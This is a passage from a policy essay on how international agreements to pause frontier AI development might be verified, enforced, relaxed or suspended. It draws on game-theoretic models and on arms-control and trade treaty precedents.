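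Both methods apply only to capacity built after the deal. Kokotajlo imagines two countries that sign in 2029, when they are a year away from superintelligence. By 2033 they might have enough computing power to get there in a month. Destroying the new chips would return them to roughly where they started. That removes some of the gain from defection, but the countries would still have to negotiate the agreement again.

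### Would anyone press the button?

Tom Davidson, a critic of the plan, doubts that the threat to destroy a rival's chips would deter a breach. A country that carries it out can expect to lose its own chips in return, with enormous economic damage, so it might prefer to let the rival break the deal.

Suppose that if the United States pressed the button, China would retaliate and the United States would lose 20, in invented units. A Chinese project has a 10% chance of causing the United States a loss of 100. The expected loss is 10, so the United States does nothing. It would press the button only if it put the chance of disaster above 20%. A few years later, the economy depends more heavily on AI, and pressing the button would cause a loss of 50. The United States would then tolerate a chance of disaster of up to 50%.

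Kokotajlo accepts that the cost would be huge and would grow, but he wants it to be high so that nobody destroys data centres over a tariff dispute. He argues that a government that holds back has decided the danger is not so great, and that by then the world has had several slower years to study it. This is only partly convincing, since in the example the United States holds back in the later years because acting has become so expensive, even if the danger has also grown. Kokotajlo's own greatest worry is that regulators will approve something that turns out to be very dangerous.

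Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* says that if nobody presses the button, the chips that accumulate during the slowdown will speed up the race that follows. It estimates that if the deal broke down in 2033, AI progress would be 25 times faster, so a year's progress could take two weeks. In 2040 it would be about 600 times faster, and a year's progress could take less than a day. A comment on the piece says the real speed-up would be smaller, because some experiments take a fixed time however many chips are available.

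How much harm a failed deal would do depends on the risk without a deal. Forethought points out that if a fast race would almost certainly kill everyone, a failed deal that makes the race faster changes little. If the risk without a deal were only 10%, a failed deal could leave the world much worse off than no deal.

Davidson would instead stop building data centres and let companies improve their software. If that deal failed, the countries would still need time to build more chips. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative, but prefers his own version because governments can destroy chips but cannot make people forget an algorithm. Extra chips could also run safety methods that need more computing power. Kokotajlo's argument depends on the countries really destroying the chips, and Davidson's is stronger if they would not.

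### Other objections to Plan A

Publishing research could help others build dangerous AI. A commenter on the announcement of the plan argued that researchers would probably find and publish a method that needs only modest hardware, and that controls on large data centres would then stop working. The AI Futures Project replied that restricting what scientists may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. It was open to stricter rules if governments had the will to impose them and could limit the harm. Another participant noted a problem with keeping such a method secret: if only the American and Chinese governments knew of it, each could use it without the other finding out.

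Others would rather shut down frontier AI development, an option called Plan S. Kokotajlo's main objection is that a shutdown would eventually collapse and full-speed development would resume. But on the announcement thread, the AI Futures Project called Plan S a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A".

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a plan cannot assume the political change it depends on. He reports that Plan A's authors individually gave it a 3–15% chance of happening, and that their analysis put the chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years at about 48%. The page for the 80,000 Hours interview, recorded in late July, gives 5–20% for Plan A or something like it. The authors reply that they are recommending a course of action rather than predicting one, and that every alternative they know of is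 worse. Kokotajlo still puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%.

He has also conceded that the plan relies too much on a deal with China. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then seek an agreement if China races ahead.

### When should the limits end?

Finke starts from a weaker agreement than the other two. Under it, the NATO countries and China cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system, but they cannot switch off each other's chips. Violators might face sanctions or a referral to the UN Security Council, but the main reason to comply is reputation. AI would keep improving under the cap through better data and algorithms.

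Finke calls conditions for raising the cap "relaxation conditions." He looked for models in arms control and environmental agreements, including START, the Washington Naval Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement. None set specific criteria for ending the whole treaty once it had succeeded. Some had fixed terms, but most exit rules covered states that wanted to leave before the treaty had achieved its purpose.

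He judges possible conditions by four criteria. Accuracy is whether a condition tracks the real level of risk, even when companies or governments try to manipulate it. Verifiability is whether everyone can tell that it has been met. Preservation of sovereignty is whether a state keeps a plausible way out if it changes its mind. Precedent is whether similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties. Finke would give accuracy the most weight, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. His table rates seven types of condition:

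| Relaxation condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None written into the agreement | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint worldwide project to develop AI | Medium | High | Low | Low |
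| Enough progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be written later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Preparedness covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, and it is the only type that Finke rates high for accuracy. But a usable test for it is hard to write. In one trial he describes, people spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and nobody succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days, so a treaty that relied on the first result would have raised the cap too soon.

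Finke therefore recommends setting the conditions later. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social disruption. These would need the parties' approval. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The plan is modeled on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members committed to research before they knew what limits to set. Unlike the convention, Finke's plan would impose a cap from the start.

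### Why four months

Finke's agreement would let a party withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that has enough chips for a training run at the cap and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when construction began would be free of the cap by the time the other country could start training.

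This four-month notice period is shorter than most, at the 28th percentile of those in 86 agreements that Koremenos and a co-author studied. It is based on current construction times, and would be too long if construction became faster or members learned of the project late. If no outside country could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, because states have disputed the use of such clauses in other treaties.

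Scher's draft sets a notice period three times as long as Finke's, to allow time to remove the departing state's ability to develop dangerous AI. Finke's is shorter so that a member can resume development in time to stay ahead of an outsider.

Finke raises the main objections to his own conditions. Companies that expect the cap to expire can spend the five years preparing to race and lobby governments as the date approaches. He replies that the parties might have to tighten the restrictions to cover such preparations, which would make the restrictions harder to enforce. Letting the new organization decide alone would avoid deadlock, but it might choose conditions that some governments found too strict and others too lax. He suggests that if unanimity proved impossible, the agreement of a chosen group of members could be enough.

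That change would matter because under his main proposal the cap lapses unless the parties agree to keep it. A government could therefore resume unrestricted development by rejecting both the new conditions and the extension, whereas under Scher's draft a Council member could keep the ban in place by rejecting any change.

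## Which lessons carry over to AI agreements

No binding limit on AI development exists yet, so evidence about how one might be suspended has to come from agreements on other subjects. How far that evidence applies depends on how quickly a breach benefits the party that commits it, whether those gains can be reversed, how well other parties can detect the breach, whether they can respond proportionately, and how many parties the agreement has to bind.

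### How quickly a breach pays off

WTO members can tolerate a procedure that takes 31 months because an illegal subsidy does roughly the same harm each month. Iran's enrichment programme is a closer match for AI. The 2015 deal limited Iran's centrifuges and uranium stockpile so that Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for a bomb, which gave other governments time to respond. An AI pause also has to leave governments enough time to respond if a party defects.

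An AI agreement would differ from the Iran deal in two ways. First, a country with one bomb still faces rivals with many more, but a lead in AI could keep growing because AI systems help develop their successors. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a study of security hardware for AI chips, warn that countries that fall behind might never catch up. Second, the Iran deal capped the number of centrifuges, while Plan A and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues let countries keep producing AI chips during the pause.

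### A clock on the pause

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how growing computing power affects the time available to respond. In the model, a leader and a follower stop developing AI when the follower is six months behind. If the follower secretly resumes and the leader does nothing, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. This takes twice as long as the original gap because the follower at first makes 81% of its progress by learning from the leader, and it has less left to learn as it gets closer.

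Both countries keep adding chips, doubling their computing power every six months. A follower that starts cheating a year into the pause is no closer to the leader than before, but it has more computing power for its research, so it needs only 8.61 months to catch up, or 5.74 months if it starts after two years.

The payoffs form a prisoners' dilemma like the one between Norra and Sund. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that advances without an answer from its rival gets 3.2, and the rival gets 0.6. Inspectors find a secret project at an average rate of m per month, and the other country has w months in which a finding is still useful. The chance that no finding arrives in time is e^(−mw). If one does arrive, the other country resumes development and the cheat gets 1.0. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

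3.2e^(−mw) + 1.0(1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

This simplifies to 2.2e^(−mw) ≤ 1.5, so mw must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. Gan calls this number the breakout temptation. With 12 months to respond, m must be at least 0.383/12, or about 0.032 findings a month.

Deterrence requires m to be at least 0.383/w. Participation sets an upper limit on m, because monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m and pausing is worth only 1.5 more than racing. Neither country will accept an m above 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Both limits can hold only if 0.383/w is at most 0.0556, so w must be at least 6.89 months.

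| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Findings needed per month | Value of pausing, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the pause is worth, and both countries would rather race.

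Even before month 18.9, a pause that deters cheating can still be unsafe. At the start of the pause, the required monitoring has only a 32% chance of catching a secret project in time. That is enough to make cheating not worth the risk, but a government that cheated anyway would probably succeed. Even if the two countries spent their whole gain from the pause on monitoring, a secret project would still have a 51% chance of escaping detection for the full 12 months.

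### What a slow response costs

These figures assume that the leader resumes development as soon as it learns of the breach. If it needs a month to respond, the catch-up time has to be at least 7.89 months, and the pause can hold only until month 14.8. If it needs two months, the pause can hold only until month 10.9.

The procedure in the Iran deal takes 65 days, slightly more than two months, from complaint to restored sanctions. If an AI agreement used the same procedure and nobody could respond until it ended, the pause would stop being sustainable a little before month 10.9, about eight months earlier than with an immediate response. The three months' notice in the Vienna Convention would bring that date to about month 7, and any delay longer than 5.1 months would rule out cooperation from the first day. These figures are only illustrative, since a government could prepare its response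 while the procedure ran. But they suggest that the deadlines of hours and days in Scher's draft are a better model for AI than anything in trade law.

Other changes also move the date. If monitoring costs half as much, the pause can hold until at least month 31.8, but if it costs twice as much, the pause can't start. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and can verify it, the pause becomes safer and therefore more valuable, and it can hold until month 25.5. If computing power doubles every three months instead of six, the pause can hold only until month 10.9. If computing power stopped growing, the catch-up time in the model would no longer shrink during the pause. This supports Tom Davidson's proposal to stop building data centres, though he made it for a different reason.

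A follower with as much computing power as the leader could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months. At the assumed cost of monitoring, no pause between two such countries would be sustainable. Finke estimates that the United States leads China by about seven months, but by Gan's reasoning, the length of the lead matters less than whether China could close it without learning from American companies.

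### How far to trust the model

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring as illustrations, and says no evidence guides the values given to survival and strategic control. The 12-month catch-up time is the AI Futures Project's judgement. The model also assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond to a secret advance by the leader. If that window shrinks too, and 12 months of full-speed progress is enough for the leader to win, the pause can hold only until month 12.4.

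It isn't clear that catching up would give a follower a lasting advantage. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes a leader that waits out a full 36-month pause. The leader then resumes and is still the first to reach AI that outperforms top human experts, at month 39.6. The game therefore applies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country could use it against its rival.

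The model covers a single round of decisions. A country that breaks out can't change its mind, nobody can punish it later, and the two sides can't restore the pause. In the fishing treaty, by contrast, the prospect of future seasons made compliance worthwhile, and the restart rule limited the damage from false alarms. Repeated renewals might make an AI pause easier to sustain than Gan's figures suggest, though false alarms, which the model excludes, might make it harder.

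The direction of the result is therefore more reliable than the date, and month 18.9 is not a forecast. As long as computing power grows and the other inputs stay the same, the time to respond gets shorter, even if the gap between the two countries looks unchanged.

### Gains that nobody can give back

Iran's engineers kept what they had learned about centrifuges after the UN sanctions returned, but they still needed large halls of centrifuges to use that knowledge. The problem is more severe with AI. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a country could delete a dangerous model and still be unable to prove that it had kept no copy. The largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it.

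A restart rule for AI therefore can't require the offender to return to its earlier position. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to monitor the computers that run AI systems as well as those that train new ones, including small clusters.

Barnett rates training such a model as almost impossible to reverse, but rates a state's refusal of verification and the subversion of chip monitoring as reversible. This favours an early trigger. The Kyoto Protocol's enforcement branch suspended countries for poor emissions reports, years before it could judge whether they had emitted too much, and the countries then corrected their reports. Under an AI agreement, an incomplete list of chips or a refused inspection could likewise trigger a response, without proof of a forbidden training run. But the Kyoto countries wanted to get back into a market, so an AI agreement would need something of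 similar value to withhold, such as new chips.

### What inspectors can see

New START is the closest precedent for detection. Satellites could count missiles but not the warheads inside them. Similarly, it is easier to find a large data centre than to tell whether its chips are training a new model or running an old one.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that outsiders could use measures such as power consumption to tell whether chips were training a model or serving users if a government was trying to deceive them. One of their more promising ideas is to limit the data passing in and out of each group of, say, 128 chips. The chips could still send text to users but could not exchange enough data to take part efficiently in a large training run. They would find undeclared chips by tracking chips from the factory instead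 of searching for secret data centres. They judged in 2024 that most of the methods they reviewed still needed years of development.

A fixed limit on computing power becomes less restrictive every year, because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to train an equally capable model. New START's limit of 1,550 warheads, by contrast, meant much the same in 2026 as in 2010. At the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, a model that now takes their full training limit could be trained below their monitoring threshold in a little over four years. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed falls by up to 60-fold each year, which would shorten that to a little over one year.

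### How much the first defector gains

Aarne and Petrie study chips with a built-in security processor, which they call flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. The processor could prove to other governments what a chip has been doing, or stop the chip from doing certain things. They compare two kinds of agreement. Under a verification-based agreement, the processor only provides evidence of what the chip has done, and governments punish violations by other means. Under a ruleset-based agreement, the processor blocks forbidden work, and the rules change only when the participating governments sign an update.

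In their model, continued cooperation is worth 1 and winning an AI race is worth 1.5. Losing the race is worth 0, as is a catastrophe, and a race has a 10% chance of causing one. If the first country to defect wins the race with probability P, its expected value is 1.5 × 0.9 × P, which is less than the value of cooperating when P is below 0.74.

A verification-based agreement should keep P close to 0.5, because the other country can resume development as soon as it learns of the breach. Under a ruleset-based agreement, P could be much higher, because a country that secretly finds a way around the rules can move ahead while its rivals' chips are still locked. Aarne and Petrie therefore think that a verification-based agreement would probably be more stable. But it could collapse overnight, since every country would have plenty of unrestricted chips, whereas locked chips make it harder for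 a government to leave suddenly and openly.

The threshold depends heavily on how much governments value winning and losing. If winning is worth 2, P has to stay below 0.56. Aarne and Petrie concede that states would probably prefer losing to a human rival over a catastrophe. If losing to a rival is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the threshold falls from 0.74 to about 0.68.

In this model, a more dangerous race always makes the agreement more stable. Above a certain level of risk, even a country sure to win the race does better by not defecting. The paper prints that threshold as 1/1.5, or 67%, but its own inequality gives 1 − 1/1.5, or 33%. The result depends on the assumption that the victim of a breach always responds by racing.

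### Why resuming development is a poor penalty

In Gan's model, after a timely finding of defection, the victim can race, which is worth 1.0, or keep waiting, which is worth 0.6. Racing is better, but it raises the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 40%. If the chance of catastrophe in a two-country race were above 53% and Gan's other numbers stayed the same, the victim would do better to wait, and a rival that knew this would have no reason to fear detection.

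Gan also uses the risks from the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a race from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader's threat to resume becomes credible only after 6.1 months, when safety research has made a race less dangerous, and the pause can then hold until month 10.4. In a milder version, where a race carries a 28% risk, the threat is credible from the start, but the pause is so little better than a race that monitoring stops being worthwhile almost immediately. A pause that relies on this threat needs a danger great enough to justify pausing but small enough that a government would resume.

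The snapback of UN sanctions on Iran is the closest earlier case, because it also provided one very large penalty for breaches of any size. But the sanctions harmed Iran far more than they harmed the governments that restored them. If the victim of a breach of an AI agreement resumes development, it endangers itself, the offender and every country that complied.

The usual argument for suspension also fails for AI. Norra and Sund can overfish for two seasons and then return to the catch limit. But after a year of renewed AI development, both countries would have more capable models that neither could prove it had deleted, and a new pause would start from a more dangerous level. The penance rule, under which the offender complies while the victim does not, doesn't solve this, because the victim's development adds to the danger.

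### Narrower responses

The alternative is a penalty that falls mainly on the offender. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a country caught cheating could rebuild trust by accepting more intrusive inspections for a time. Barnett describes two stronger measures for cases where governments don't trust the monitoring of chips. Inspectors could see everything the chips are running, or the country could switch the chips off and let its rival's inspectors confirm that the chips have no power. These measures could form an escalation ladder. Switching off the chips, the last step, would cost the offender the income from its AI services without making anyone's AI more capable.

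Aarne and Petrie also consider chips that go missing. A government might move some to a secret site and claim they were lost in transit, though some chips really will be lost. If each chip needs a signed licence to keep working, the issuing authority can refuse licences for the missing ones. This removes the benefit of cheating without anyone having to determine whether the government lied. Similarly, Ukraine's guarantee brought Russia back to the grain deal without a finding about the drones.

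Under a ruleset-based agreement, the chips' rules could expire after, say, three months unless all the main governments signed an update. If the governments could not agree, the chips would shut down or allow only small or pre-approved tasks, so a deadlock would bring restrictions back, as with the snapback. But a country that had secretly unlocked its own chips could disable everyone else's by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a majority, or some other share of the governments, extend the existing rules.

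Gan's numbers allow a rough estimate of how severe a narrower penalty must be. Suppose a timely finding stops the secret project, the offender is penalized, and the pause continues. At the start of the pause, the chance of a timely finding is 32%, and the offender must lose at least 1.5 from the penalty, as much as it would lose from a race. If the two countries buy all the monitoring they are willing to pay for, the chance rises to 49% and a penalty of about 0.74 is enough. Milder penalties therefore depend on better detection. They also depend on the offender accepting them. If a government refuses to stop, the others are left with sanctions or force.

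### How many countries, and whether AI is easier to police

New START had two parties, and an AI agreement could also begin with two. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. New START lasted 15 years without China, but an AI agreement would need to bring in other countries much sooner.

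Even so, an AI agreement may be easier to police than some older agreements. Scher and colleagues argue that checking compliance is practical because frontier development takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips. A few factories make nearly all of these chips, and Barnett notes that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research that the draft treaty would ban. By comparison, CITES depends on customs officers in 185 parties, and most of the ceasefires that Park studied left out at least one armed group.

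The treaties on oil pollution are the most encouraging precedent. Tanker crews complied almost perfectly once governments began checking whether ships had the right tanks instead of trying to catch crews discharging oil. In an AI agreement, counting chips has the same advantage over trying to judge what researchers intend.

Barnett warns that this advantage may not last. Smugglers already move chips out of sight, governments that expect a ban may stockpile them, and new methods could let many small clusters train a model together. An early agreement would therefore be easier to police than a late one. Scher and Thiergart add that inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately, without waiting for better technology. Governments would have to let them in, and Barnett expects some may refuse to open their military sites.
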